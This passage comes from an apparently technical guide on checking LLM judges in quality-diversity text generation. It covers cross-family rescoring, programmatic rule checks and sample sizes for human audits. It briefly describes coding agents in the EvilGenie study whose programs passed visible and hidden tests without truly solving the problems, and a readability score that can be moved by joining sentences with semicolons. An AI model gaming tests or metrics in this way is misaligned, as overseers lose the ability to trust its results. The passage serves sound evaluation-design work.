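*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* includes a test of this kind outside MAP-Elites. After the optimization, the researchers rescored 12 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, which came from a different model family than the original judges. The improvement was 0.129 by its scores and 0.069 by the original judges' scores, so the gain was not limited to judges from the original family. One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The new judge's decisions matched 91.1% of these labels on relevance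 and 80.0% on factual support.

A held-out check can have the same gaps as the original one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) hid up to 30% of the tests for programming problems from AI agents. In three cases, a program that didn't solve the problem in general passed both the visible and the hidden tests, because neither set covered the inputs where it failed.

### Rules for what a program can check

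Some of the faults in the 2023 archives can be found without a judge. A search for the words "random opinion piece" would have caught all five opinions with leftover announcements. A check for identical sentences would have rejected the blackmail story that was one sentence written twice, and counting lines would have kept a three-line poem out of the sonnet cells. Running such checks first also saves money, since rejected texts require no judge calls.

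The rules catch only the problems they were written to detect. For example, the check for identical sentences would miss the opinion that states a preference for restaurant vegetables three times in slightly different words. If the search drops exact repetitions, near-repetitions may replace them.

A rule can also replace the judge on an axis, but a change in its score may not reflect a meaningful change in the text. Guo and colleagues measured readability with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which depends on word and sentence length. Joining short sentences with semicolons can therefore move a story to a cell for harder texts without changing its vocabulary or plot.

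People can check such a rule once and then rely on the result for similar material. For their coding task, Guo and colleagues wrote a program that sorted solutions by programming style. It was right on 93.5% of the 200 samples they checked by hand. Stories and poems have fewer features of this kind, mainly line counts, rhyme and narration.

### Human audits

An audit estimates what share of the archive is misfiled by having people label a random sample of elites. The readers shouldn't see the judge's labels, and they need a "none of these" option. For a very large archive, the number of texts required is

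n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the misfiled share, E is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Since p is unknown, the safe choice is 0.5, which requires the most texts. For a margin of ten percentage points, n₀ = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. A real archive has a limited number of elites, N, so fewer are enough:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

| Elites in the archive | Texts to read |
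|---|---|
| 20 | 17 |
| 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 78 |

An archive of 20 or 25 elites is small enough to read in full. If readers sample 50 texts at random from an archive of 100 and find 15 misfiled, the estimated misfiling rate is 30%, with a range of about 21% to 39%. Comparing two halves of that archive, such as happy and tragic endings, would take 34 texts from each half to estimate each rate with the same precision.

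These margins cover only the random variation in which texts are sampled. If 20% of texts are misfiled and a reader gets one label in ten wrong in either direction, the measured rate will average 26% (18% correctly identified plus 8% wrongly disputed), however many texts the reader checks. Having two readers label each text and discuss their disagreements reduces this error. At two minutes per text, labeling 50 texts takes two readers a little over three hours of combined time.

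The sample has to be random. *BAITBENCH* warns that its results are not an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy, because the people who checked its runs concentrated on difficult cases. Gabor and colleagues reviewed every solution that an automatic check had flagged and spot-checked some of the others. This finds many faults but gives only a lower limit on how common they are. Both approaches are better for removing bad texts than for estimating how many there are.

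Auditing the archive during the search could reduce the effect of the judge's errors as well as measure it. If readers remove a misfiled or overrated elite halfway through, the search can't use it as an example in the second half. How much a mid-run audit would improve the final archive remains untested. Repeating the audit need not multiply the work, because readers can check only the elites added since the last audit.
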